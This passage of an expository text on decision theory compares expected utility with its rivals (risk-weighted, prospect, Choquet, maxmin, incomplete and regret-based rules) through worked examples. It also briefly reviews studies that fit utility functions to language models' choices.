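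In the smaller American experiment, the median for Afriat's index was 0.889, compared with 0.730 for the index that Polisson and his co-authors adapted to expected utility. The interpreter would have to shrink the typical person's budgets by 11 per cent to fit some utility function, but by 27 per cent to fit an expected utility function. People who scored a perfect 1 on Afriat's index varied as much in e as everyone else. A high score on Afriat's index is therefore poor evidence that someone nearly maximises expected utility.

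The two measures designed for expected utility also disagree about many people. One participant divided almost every budget nearly equally but often put slightly more into the more expensive account. He had a large e because he responded to prices in the wrong direction, but he scored 1 on the budget measure, presumably because this mistake wastes very little money. Other participants had a small e but did badly on the budget measure.

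A single bad choice can also determine e. In the smaller American experiment, everyone faced the same budgets, including one in which one account was about 4.6 times as expensive as the other. Choices on that budget gave 172 people exactly the same e, about 3.59. Echenique and colleagues dropped each person's worst one or two choices to check whether their main results depended on such choices, and the general pattern remained.

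They also tested whether people who maximise expected utility but misperceive prices could have produced these scores. Under their strictest assumption, they rejected this explanation for 30 per cent of Choi's participants, and for 11 and 21 per cent in the two American experiments. These results depend heavily on how much misperception they allow. Almost nobody is exactly consistent, but many people are close enough that noise could explain the difference.

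### A consistent core plus noise

An interpreter can also build noise into the model from the start. In a random-utility model, a person has stable utilities, but random variation affects each choice. The interpreter estimates the utilities and the noise together, usually by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early version in 1927. In his model, the utility of each option varies around an average. If the variations are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

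P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an option's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x is better than y by 1 on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the person chooses x about 84 per cent of the time.

In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, proposed a simpler formula. Each option has a positive value v, and the person chooses x over y with probability v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)). Luce's model also assumes that adding other options doesn't change the relative chances of choosing x and y. This assumption can be badly wrong when options are similar. If Ruth is equally likely to choose Rome and Oslo, and the interpreter adds a second trip to Rome with a different airline, the model implies that she will now choose Oslo only a third of the time. She would probably still choose Oslo about half the time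 and split the rest of her choices between the two trips to Rome.

The values that best fit Ruth's choices in Luce's model, with 100 choices for each pair, are about 2.31 for Rome, 1.23 for Oslo and 1 for Lima. They give these predictions:

| Choice | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Rome over Oslo | 90% | 65% |
| Oslo over Lima | 80% | 55% |
| Lima over Rome | 55% | 30% |

The model ranks the holidays as the count of conflicting choices did, but every prediction is about 25 points too low, so even the nearest agent of this kind isn't very close to Ruth. In both Thurstone's and Luce's models, the option a person chooses more than half the time has the higher utility, so no set of utilities can reproduce a cycle of majority choices. Letting Ruth's ranking change from day to day wouldn't fit her choices either, because her three frequencies add up to 2.25, which is above the limit of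 2.

These models work well only if the errors behave as the interpreter assumes. In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme fitted expected utility and several of its rivals separately to each person's choices between pairs of gambles, adding normally distributed noise to the difference in value within each pair. They concluded that expected utility plus noise described behaviour reasonably well, and suggested that researchers pay more attention to the noise. Experiments on error have since shown that the estimated utilities can be wrong when the noise is lopsided or varies between questions.

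Researchers have used the same methods to fit utilities to the choices of large language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest the estimated chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 per cent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a similar increase in coherence with capability on new sets of options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, although offering models outcomes with high utilities didn't improve their work. But the utilities are less stable when the outcomes change. Ajavi, Chowdhury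 and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. Improving an outcome should never make a model with coherent preferences choose it less often, but on average only 59.5 per cent of the series of versions met this condition, and larger models did not reliably do better. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. The models' prices for single items often conflicted with their direct comparisons of two items, so no single utility function fitted both.

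### Ann's nearest agents

Ann's preference for A over B requires x, her utility for $5m, to be below 1.1, and her preference for D over C requires it to be above 1.1. Since she prefers $5m to $1m, which has a utility of 1, x is also greater than 1. An interpreter who counts mistaken preferences finds two ranges that miss only one:

| Utility of $5m | Fits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 1.1 | A over B | D over C |
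| Above 1.1 | D over C | A over B |

These values of x describe very different people. Someone in the lower range values the extra $4m so little that she would rather have $1m for certain than a 90 per cent chance of $5m. Someone with x = 2 would give up the certain $1m for any chance of $5m above 50 per cent.

A random-utility model gives a third answer. The expected utility of A minus that of B is 0.11 − 0.10x, and so is the expected utility of C minus that of D. If the noise is the same for both pairs, the model must predict that Ann chooses A over B as often as she chooses C over D. If she in fact always chooses A and always chooses D, the best fit predicts 50 per cent for each pair, which requires x = 1.1. The nearest agent is therefore indifferent within each pair, even though Ann has a firm preference in both.

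More data may not settle the matter. Earlier, Ann's indifference between two long shots put x at 2. But if she feels no special regret, her indifference between $1m for certain and a 95 per cent chance of $5m implies that x is about 1.05. The nearest agent will therefore have a higher utility for $5m if the interpreter asks mostly about long shots than if they ask mostly about giving up a certain million. The interpreter could collect hundreds of answers and get a precise estimate that mainly reflects which questions they chose.

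### Whether an approximation is good enough

Meacham and Weisberg call this use of representation theorems the approximate view. On this view, people roughly satisfy the axioms, and their credences and utilities are roughly those of a nearby consistent agent. Meacham and Weisberg accept that scientists often use idealised models, but point out that almost any model is approximately true if the standard is loose enough. They argue that the claim is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction does better, but several other decision rules predict people's preferences more accurately.

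A model that is worse at predicting preferences may still be good at measuring beliefs, but it can get utilities wrong. Ruth was indifferent between winning £100 on heads and winning £100 on tails. If she gives extra weight to the worse outcome of a bet but treats the two bets alike, her credence in heads is still 1/2. She also valued a coin bet on £100 at £30, which gave u(£30) = 0.5. If the better prize gets a weight of only 0.4 in her decisions, then u(£30) is 0.4. To know how large the error is, the interpreter needs some idea of which rule she follows, and an expected utility model can't provide this by itself.

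Meacham and Weisberg also object that the approximate view is too vague to explain what credences and utilities are. It implies only that people tend to stake more on an event when they are more confident of it, which everyone already knew. This is a serious problem for a constructivist. She could define a person's utilities as those of the nearest consistent agent, but then Ann's utility for $5m would depend on which measure of distance the constructivist chose. The problem is less serious for realists, who think Ann has a utility for $5m whatever the measure and can treat the nearest agent's utility as an estimate that might be wrong. But they still have to explain why the preferences that don't fit are measurement errors and not part of what Ann wants.

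The counterfactual view holds that *if* someone's preferences satisfied the axioms, the theorem would correctly describe her credences and utilities, so it needs no claim about how closely people actually satisfy them. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has any evidence about this, since people are so far from satisfying all the axioms. They compare it to claiming that if humans were perfect utilitarians, they would be free of bodily desires. Perhaps they would, but they might instead have very strong wills, or feel a close friendship with every sentient being. Similarly, people could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, and in some of them the theorem would misdescribe their beliefs. Even if the counterfactual claim is true, an interpreter learns nothing from it about the credences and utilities that people have now.

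This objection is convincing when a person would have to change in many ways to become consistent. It is weaker when the change is small and the interpreter can observe it. Suppose Ruth chose Lima over Rome because she misread the price of the Lima trip, and she switches to Rome when someone points this out. The interpreter now has a good reason to reverse that preference rather than either of the other two, and can attribute the ranking Rome, Oslo, Lima to her. She presumably liked the holidays just as much before she noticed the price. If Ann understands the conflict between her choices and stands by both, the interpreter sees no such correction, and the nearest consistent agent may be very different from her.

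## Changing the decision rule to match the preferences

Suppose Ann always chooses A over B and D over C, stands by both choices, and shows no sign of fearing regret or disappointment. The nearest expected utility maximiser differs from her on one of these preferences. The interpreter can instead suppose that Ann has ordinary credences and utilities but combines them by a different rule.

Economists and philosophers have devised many such rules, and most have their own representation theorems. A theorist usually weakens one axiom of expected utility, keeps most of the others, and proves that any preferences satisfying the revised axioms fit a more general formula.

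### Giving extra weight to worse outcomes

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed a rule for lotteries with known chances, in which the weight of an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. Buchak extended the idea to credences and called the result risk-weighted expected utility. To apply it, the interpreter lists an act's outcomes from worst to best. The agent is certain to get at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each improvement then counts according to the probability of doing at least that well:

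REU(act) = u(x₁) + r(p(x₂ or better)) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p(x₃ or better)) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

The risk function r turns probabilities into weights. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Suppose Ann's risk function is r(p) = p², and her utilities for $0, $1m and $5m are 0, 1 and 2:

| Lottery | Calculation | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
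|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted scores put A above B and D above C, as Ann does. Raising her chance of a prize from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.0021. As Buchak notes in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), utilities can produce Allais's pattern only if r(0.11) − r(0.10) is less than 1 − r(0.99). For an expected utility maximiser, both differences are 0.01.

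An interpreter who uses this rule attributes a third attitude to Ann, alongside her credences and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why an interpreter might want one. Two people would both rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but won't risk a certain cup without the chance of a much bigger gain. Under expected utility theory, both must value the second cup less than the first. With squared weighting, the second person can value every cup at 1 and still value the coin toss at only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, less than the 1 for a certain cup.

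Explaining all caution by the shape of the utility function also has strange consequences for larger bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. Someone with squared weighting who values every dollar equally refuses the small bet, which is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5 to her, but accepts the large bet if the prize is more than $3,000. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks Rabin's result strongly suggests that utility functions can't fully explain plausible levels of caution, but he also discusses whether a single risk function applies to all of a person's choices.

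How the interpreter describes the outcomes still matters. Someone who wins a million doesn't know how the rest of her life will go, so the prize is a kind of gamble. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg objected in 2017 that Buchak's model becomes risk-seeking when Allais's prizes are described in one natural way that allows for this uncertainty.

### The axiom that gives way

Buchak's rule violates the sure-thing principle but satisfies a restricted version of it. The tradeoff consistency axiom in Köbberling and Wakker's *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility* (2003) makes the restriction easy to see. The axiom concerns how an interpreter measures differences in utility.

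Buchak's example of someone with squared weighting is called Rhoda. Suppose she values every pound equally and bets on a fair coin. The better outcome of each gamble gets a weight of 1/4 and the worse outcome gets 3/4, so she is indifferent between the two gambles in each row:

| Heads, tails | Heads, tails | Value of each |
|---|---|---|
| £50, £80 | £40, £110 | 57.5 |
| £30, £80 | £20, £110 | 42.5 |
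| £70, £40 | £40, £70 | 47.5 |
| £30, £40 | £20, £70 | 32.5 |

In the top two rows, getting £50 instead of £40 on heads makes up for getting £80 instead of £110 on tails, and so does getting £30 instead of £20 on heads. An interpreter who assumes Rhoda maximizes expected utility infers that the utility gap between £40 and £50 equals the gap between £20 and £30. By the same reasoning, the bottom two rows imply that the gap between £40 and £70 also equals the gap between £20 and £30. Then £50 and £70 would have the same utility, although Rhoda prefers £70.

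Tradeoff consistency rules out such conflicts. The weaker version, comonotonic tradeoff consistency, applies only to gambles whose payoffs rank the states in the same order. The gamble that pays £70 on heads and £40 on tails is the only one in the table that pays more on heads, so the weaker axiom does not apply to the comparison that produced the conflict.

Köbberling and Wakker prove two parallel theorems. Both assume a rich enough supply of prizes, and both require that preferences be complete and transitive, that they satisfy a version of continuity, and that improving an outcome never make an act worse. If the agent's preferences also satisfy full tradeoff consistency, she maximises expected utility. If they satisfy the comonotonic version instead, she maximises Choquet expected utility, which is more general and includes risk-weighted utility as a special case.

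Buchak's theorem adds an axiom that makes the agent's bets fit one probability function. The agent's preferences then determine a unique credence function, a unique risk function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak links each function to different preferences. Tradeoffs between gambles that order the states the same way, from worst outcome to best, reveal the agent's utilities. Choices about which event to bet on reveal which event the agent thinks is more likely. The risk function corresponds to how much better a gamble's other outcomes must be to compensate the agent for a worse outcome in its best event.

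### Gains, losses and prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1992, also weights outcomes by rank, as Quiggin's rule does. Their 1979 version weighted each probability separately, which can make an agent prefer less money. If the weight of p is p², £100 for certain has a weight of 1. An even chance of £100 or £101 has two weights of 0.25, so it scores only about half as much, although it can't pay less. In the 1979 version, they dealt with this by supposing that people discard options they can see are dominated before weighing the rest.

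Cumulative prospect theory also treats gains and losses differently. For a gamble that offers a gain g with probability p and otherwise a loss l, the formula is

V = w⁺(p) × v(g) + w⁻(1 − p) × v(−l),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and v measures the value of a change from the person's reference point. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain and both weights are 0.5, an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100 is worth 75 − 100 = −25, so the person refuses it.

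The theory further restricts tradeoff consistency to gambles that have gains in the same states and losses in the same states. Given enough preferences, both weighting functions are unique. Utility is unique except for its unit, because the reference point fixes the zero.

The interpreter therefore has to find the reference point. Suppose a woman values every extra dollar equally but counts losses double. If she expects nothing, $2,000 is worth 500 units more to her than $1,500. If someone has promised her $2,000, she sees $1,500 as a loss, and $2,000 is worth 1,000 units more. Buchak suggests that the interpreter might correct for this if a reference point merely makes people misjudge how much they want something. But if people have no desires independent of how someone presents the choice, the interpreter has no stable desires to attribute to them.

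### Separating belief from attitude to risk

Under expected utility, an interpreter who knows someone's utilities can work out her credence in an event from how much she values one bet. Under risk-weighted utility, a bet that yields a utility of 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise is worth r(p(E)). If the bet is worth 0.25 to her, she might have a credence of 0.25 and weight probabilities neutrally, or have a credence of 0.5 and square probabilities.

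The opposite bet distinguishes these attributions:

| Attribution | Bet on E | Bet against E |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.25, neutral weighting | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Credence 0.5, squared weighting | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An interpreter who never offers the opposite bet might not notice anything wrong. Köbberling and Wakker point out that if all acts rank the states in the same order, an agent who follows a rank-dependent rule looks like an expected utility maximiser whose probabilities are the decision weights. If Rhoda only ever saw gambles that paid more on heads, her preferences would be consistent, and the interpreter would attribute to her a credence of 0.25 in heads.

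Ruth's bets on the weather show how the interpreter can test a particular risk function. She valued a coin bet on £100 at £30, a coin bet on £100 or £30 at £60, and a coin bet on £30 at £12. If she squares probabilities, her utilities for £12, £30 and £60 are 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.4375. Her bet on rain was worth £60, which gives a credence of √0.4375, or about 0.66. Her bet on a dry day was worth £12, which gives a credence of 0.25. These add up to about 0.91, so if Ruth squares probabilities, her credences don't obey the laws of probability. Expected utility gave credences of 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1.

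Another risk function might still fit, but the interpreter can use known chances to avoid guessing the function's shape. If Ruth values a bet on rain as much as a bet on 75 tickets out of 100, then r(p(rain)) = r(0.75), and her credence in rain is 0.75 for any risk function that always rises. This assumes that she treats the weather and the tickets in the same way, and Ellsberg found that many people don't.

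### Unknown chances

Ellsberg's pattern rules out risk-weighted utility as well as expected utility, because both require a probability function that fits the person's bets. Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler developed in the 1980s, gives up this requirement:

CEU(act) = u(x₁) + v(x₂ or better) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + v(x₃ or better) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

The function v gives each event a number from 0 to 1, and never gives an event a lower number than any event it contains. But the numbers for an event and its negation needn't add up to 1. In Schmeidler's theorem, the independence axiom applies only to acts that rank the states in the same order.

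Even Ines has a Choquet representation. No probability function fitted her comparisons because she thought {2,5} more likely than {1,3,4}. The interpreter can give every event its total weight divided by 51, as before, but swap the numbers for these two events, giving v({2,5}) = 27/51 and v({1,3,4}) = 24/51. This fits all her dollar bets. With only two prizes, though, any other numbers in the same order would fit too, so v is unique only if she also has preferences about more prizes.

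Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler offered a different rule in 1989, maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set of probability functions and values each act at its lowest expected utility across the set:

MEU(act) = the minimum of EU(act), calculated with each p in the set.

Independence now applies only when the agent mixes two acts with an outcome that is the same in every state. A new axiom requires that if she is indifferent between two acts, she finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. Suppose Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, and the same is true of a bet on yellow. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person could reasonably prefer to do that. The preferences determine the utility function, up to the choice of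 zero and unit, and a unique set of probabilities, provided that the set includes its boundary and all averages of its members.

The encyclopedia describes several other rules that also fit Ellsberg's pattern. The table gives the value of each bet when winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0:

| Attribution | Red | Black | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choquet, with v = 1/9 for black and 4/9 for red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
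| Maxmin, with black anywhere from 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A weight of 3/4 on the lowest expected utility and 1/4 on the highest | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Equal weights on the lowest expected utility and a best estimate | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The best estimate in the last row is that the urn holds as many black balls as yellow ones. Each bet on the urn has the same value under both of the last two attributions, because that estimate lies exactly halfway along the range. But under one, the person has a best guess about the black balls and only half trusts it, while under the other, she has no best guess and leans towards the worst case.

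Bets on the event E raise the same problem. If the person values both the bet on E and the bet against it at 0.25, she may have a credence of 0.5 in E and square it, or a non-additive credence of 0.25 in both E and its negation. She may also have a set of credences in E from 0.25 to 0.75 and value each bet by the least favorable one. If she values a bet on a fair coin at 0.5, she doesn't square known chances, which can rule out the first explanation.

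More bets won't necessarily distinguish the remaining two. Schmeidler proved that if v is convex, which is the usual way to model an aversion to unknown chances, Choquet expected utility gives every act the same value as maxmin does with a suitable set of probabilities. We then can't tell from a person's preferences over acts whether she has unusual beliefs or is cautious about what she doesn't know. A constructivist can say there is no difference, but a realist who thinks there is one needs evidence other than these preferences.

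### Incomplete preferences

Instead of being a pessimist, an agent with a set of probabilities might have no preference between two options when different probabilities in the set favor different options. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and showed that some utility function still gives a higher expected utility to whichever option the agent strictly prefers. But this function also ranks pairs of options that the agent doesn't rank, so an interpreter who used it alone would attribute to her preferences she doesn't have.

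Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found a two-way version in 2004. The agent has a set of utility functions, and

A is at least as good as B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in the set.

Their theorem keeps transitivity, independence and a strong form of continuity. The preferences determine the set of utility functions, except for changes that don't affect which options rank higher on every function in it, such as adding an average of two functions already in the set. Truman Bewley proposed the corresponding rule for beliefs in 1986. His agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions, and prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. The preferences determine the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, and they determine a single set of probability functions under the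 same conditions as for maxmin.

In an example from the encyclopedia, someone can't rank a career in the army against one as a priest, and still can't when the army salary is raised slightly. Suppose her preferences are represented by a set of utility functions that give the priesthood 0.5 and the army anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with the extra salary worth 0.01. Every function in the set ranks the better-paid army career above the original one, but some rank it above the priesthood and others below. If the interpreter treats "can't rank" as "indifferent", she seems to violate transitivity, because she appears indifferent between the army and the priesthood, and between the priesthood and the better-paid army, yet prefers the better-paid army to the army. When a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice, that is a sign that the preferences are incomplete.

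The person still has to choose a career, and her choice may not reveal a preference. Bewley suggested that people keep to their current plan unless a change would be better under every probability function. Someone who follows this rule might stay in whichever career she started in, whether the army or the priesthood.

Bewley's rule and maxmin also treat Ellsberg's urn differently, even with the same set of probabilities. If the probability of black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, the maxmin agent strictly prefers to bet on red. Bewley's agent has no preference between red and black, so Bewley's rule permits Ellsberg's choices without explaining them. To tell the two rules apart, the interpreter can ask whether the person would pay a little to swap a bet on black for one on red.

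### Cycles

None of these rules allows Ruth to prefer Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Lima, and Lima to Rome. Any rule that gives each holiday a number makes her preferences transitive, and so does unanimity among several such rankings. The interpreter has to score pairs of options instead. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden did this in the regret theory they published in 1982, and Peter Fishburn developed a family of theories with the same structure. For acts, the rule is

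A is preferred to B if and only if the sum of p(s) × ψ(A(s), B(s)) over all states s is positive,

where ψ(x, y) measures how much better it is to get x when the alternative would have given y. The function is skew-symmetric, which means that ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y). If ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the rule reduces to expected utility.

Suppose Ruth's enjoyment of each holiday depends on which of three equally likely weather patterns occurs:

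| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Oslo | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lima | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose also that large differences matter disproportionately to her, so that a difference of 1 counts as 1 but a difference of 2 counts as 4. Compared with Oslo, Rome is worse by 1 under two patterns and better by 2 under the third. Its score is (−1 − 1 + 4) / 3 = 2/3, so she prefers Rome. By the same calculation, Oslo scores 2/3 against Lima, and Lima scores 2/3 against Rome.

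The interpreter can now attribute to Ruth credences in the weather patterns and a function, ψ, that compares outcomes. In the theorems for acts, the credences are unique and ψ is unique except for its unit. But Rome has no utility of its own. Ruth prefers Rome to Oslo but Lima to Rome, and nobody can say how much she wants Rome without naming an alternative. An adviser could still help her choose by using von Neumann's minimax theorem, as Fishburn (1988) does for cyclic preferences. The theorem guarantees that some lottery over the options is at least as good as each of them. For Ruth, this lottery gives each holiday an equal chance.

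For the reason Baccelli and Mongin gave, regret theory can't explain Ann's preferences if the same draw settles both lotteries. Risk-weighted utility, by contrast, can explain Ann's preferences but not Ruth's. Each of Ruth's holidays has the same chances of 1, 2 and 3, so the theory implies that she is indifferent between them.

### Why a theorem can't choose the rule

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), that it is a mistake to infer that Ann follows Buchak's rule from the fact that she satisfies Buchak's axioms. A representation theorem presupposes a rule of combination, so it can't help people decide between rules, although they commonly assume it does. Buchak's theorem identifies the credences, utilities and risk function that Ann has if she follows risk-weighted utility, but it gives no reason to believe that she follows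 it.

Preferences that violate a decision rule's necessary axiom can exclude that rule, given a description of the outcomes. Ann's choices exclude expected utility over sums of money. But Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that if outcomes are described more finely, expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He defines an outcome's new utility, as part of a particular act, as the amount it contributes to the act's value under Buchak's rule, divided by the outcome's probability.

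Buchak replies with an example like this one, in which Rhoda squares probabilities. The last column starts from the same utilities, but with 3 subtracted from each:

| Outcome | Probability | Rhoda's utility | New utility | New utility after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The act's risk-weighted utility is 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14, which is also the expected value of the new utilities. But the worst outcome now has a higher utility than the best one. Subtracting 3 from Rhoda's original utilities only moves their zero point, so it shouldn't change what the interpreter attributes to her. Yet it puts the new utility of the worst outcome back below that of the best. The new utilities reproduce Rhoda's preferences among acts but not among outcomes, which is a strong objection to treating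 them as her desires.

Pettigrew also defends expected utility without relying on a theorem, by treating the value an agent gives an act as an estimate of how good the act will turn out to be. Suppose a bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 or nothing, in units of utility. Rhoda values each bet at 25, while an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. When the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. The squares of Rhoda's errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250, and those of the expected utility maximiser add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000. Rhoda's estimates are less accurate however the coin lands. Buchak points out that this doesn't mean Rhoda will choose an act that is certain to turn out worse than another.

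Even if Pettigrew is right about how people should combine their attitudes, an interpreter needs to know how Ann actually combines hers. Buchak connects the two questions in her handbook chapter. She thinks that to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, so the right rule for interpreting people depends on what rationality requires of them. On her view, rationality allows people to choose their own risk function, within limits. Someone who denies that people aim at rationality in this way will see Pettigrew's argument as a reason for Ann to change her preferences rather than as evidence about her current attitudes.

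### How well the rules predict

If theorems can't settle which decision rule to use, comparing the rules' predictions might. Thoma notes that most alternatives to expected utility began as theories for predicting and explaining behaviour, including behaviour that may not be rational. The comparison has to use new choices, because risk-weighted utility includes expected utility as a special case and so always fits the choices already observed at least as well.

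Joshua Peterson and four co-authors compared decision rules in this way in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), using choices between gambles in about 10,000 problems. They used neural networks to find the best utility and weighting functions for each type of rule. Prospect theory models predicted choices better than expected utility models, and models in which a gamble's value also depended on the other gamble on offer did better still. This counts against every rule that gives each option a utility independent of the alternatives, although it doesn't establish that regret is the reason.

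Direct tests of rank dependence are less encouraging for rank-dependent rules. In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020), Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger raised one prize in a three-prize lottery and measured how large a cut in another prize would cancel out the gain. They then changed the third prize so that the order of the prizes switched. Suppose Rhoda, who uses a rank-dependent rule, has a 40 per cent chance of prize X, a 30 per cent chance of Y and a 30 per cent chance of Z, which is the smallest. If X is larger than Y, adding £10 to Y makes up for a cut of about £6.50 in Z. If X is smaller than Y, the same £10 makes up for a cut of only about £1.80. Bernheim and Sprenger found no evidence that people's answers changed with rank, although their weights did depend on probability.

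Most of Birnbaum and Navarrete's subjects chose F, the dominated lottery. Cumulative prospect theory rules out this choice, but a rule that weights each chance separately can predict it. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 gives weights of about 0.13, 0.19, 0.65 and 0.71 to chances of 5, 10, 85 and 90 per cent. Applied separately to the dollar prizes, these weights give E a score of about 71.5 and F a score of about 76.4. The change that stopped prospect theory from ranking dominated options higher therefore also removed its explanation of why people choose them.

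McGranaghan and colleagues' finding that people like mixtures is also hard to reconcile with squared weighting. Suppose someone who squares probabilities is indifferent between $27 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $35. If u($35) = 1, both options are worth 0.81 to her. A mixture of the two that gives her a 90 per cent chance of $27 and a 9 per cent chance of $35 is worth about 0.795, so she should prefer either option to the mixture.

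A rule can predict a person's choices well and still misdescribe their beliefs and desires. It might predict F because it captures a habit of counting large prizes, in which case its weights would describe that habit rather than how likely the person thinks each prize is. But when a rule predicts badly, the interpreter has less reason to treat the credences and utilities it assigns as states that guide the person's choices.

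### People who break the new axioms

Each new theorem is a conditional, just as Savage's is, and is silent about anyone who violates the axioms it keeps:

| Rule | Axiom weakened | Someone the rule can't represent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted utility | Tradeoff consistency | Someone with Ellsberg's preferences |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Tradeoff consistency | Someone who prefers lottery F to lottery E |
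| Choquet expected utility | Independence or tradeoff consistency | Ruth, with her cycle |
| Maxmin expected utility | Independence | Someone who dislikes mixing equally good acts |
| Sets of utilities or probabilities | Completeness | Ruth, with her cycle |
| Skew-symmetric utility for acts | Transitivity | Ann, if one draw settles both lotteries |

The interpreter can keep weakening the axioms to include more people, but then needs more evidence to attribute definite beliefs and desires to them. Let x be Ann's utility for $5m. Under expected utility, no value of x fits her two choices. If she squares probabilities, x can be anything between 1.21 and 2.99. If her risk function can take any rising shape, every x above 1 fits, so the interpreter can infer from her choices that she wants the extra $4m, but not how much.

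## Measuring belief from the orderly part of the preferences

Most of the theorems behind expected utility and its rivals apply their axioms to all of a person's preferences, but a few apply them only to preferences among a small group of simple bets. If Ann's preferences among those bets are orderly, the interpreter can measure her beliefs from them without correcting her other preferences or finding a decision rule that explains them.

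The interpreter has to specify in advance which bets they will use to measure credence, and give a reason for relying on them. If they instead kept any set of preferences that agreed with each other, the resulting credence could depend on which preferences they dropped.

### Bets with the same two prizes

Neth relies on Savage's test acts. He compares only bets with the same two prizes, so a person's desire for money and her attitude to risk affect both bets equally. If she prefers one bet, the obvious explanation is that she thinks she is more likely to win the better prize with it.

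Neth's theorem has six axioms:

- Outcome independence: as in Savage's probability principle, changing the prizes doesn't change which event Ann would rather bet on.
- Non-degeneracy: she strictly prefers some outcome to another.
- Restricted ordering: she can compare any two test acts that have the same prizes, and her preferences among them are transitive.
- Certain prize: she finds the better prize for certain at least as good as a test act, and the test act at least as good as the worse prize for certain.
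- Alternative prize: if two bets both start to pay out on a further event, which can't occur together with either of the original events, her preference between the bets stays the same.
- Event richness: if she would rather bet on X than on Y, the states divide into finitely many events, each so minor that adding it to Y would not change her preference.

Savage defended the last axiom with the example of a coin, which doesn't have to be fair. If the interpreter tosses it enough times, every particular sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that adding it to Y makes no difference.

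These axioms don't constrain most of Ann's preferences. She prefers A, a certain $1m, to B, which has three possible outcomes, and none of the axioms applies to acts with three outcomes. She also prefers D, a 10 per cent chance of $5m, to C, an 11 per cent chance of $1m. Both are test acts, but they have different prizes, so no axiom constrains how she ranks them. Savage used the sure-thing principle, which rules out Ann's choices, to show that a person's bets reflect orderly judgements of likelihood. Neth gets the same result from the certain prize and alternative prize axioms, which allow her choices.

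The axioms also permit much stranger preferences. Ann could choose Birnbaum and Navarrete's dominated lottery. She could prefer $1 if it rains to $2 if it rains, although she likes $2 more than $1. Ruth could keep her cyclic preferences among Rome, Oslo and Lima. In Neth's examples, someone can't rank a career as a doctor against one as a rock star, or finds two investment portfolios too complicated to compare.

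### From comparisons to a number

Neth proves that if Ann satisfies the first five axioms, her judgements about which events are more likely satisfy de Finetti's conditions for a qualitative probability. He also states the converse, that if her judgements form a qualitative probability, she satisfies the five axioms.

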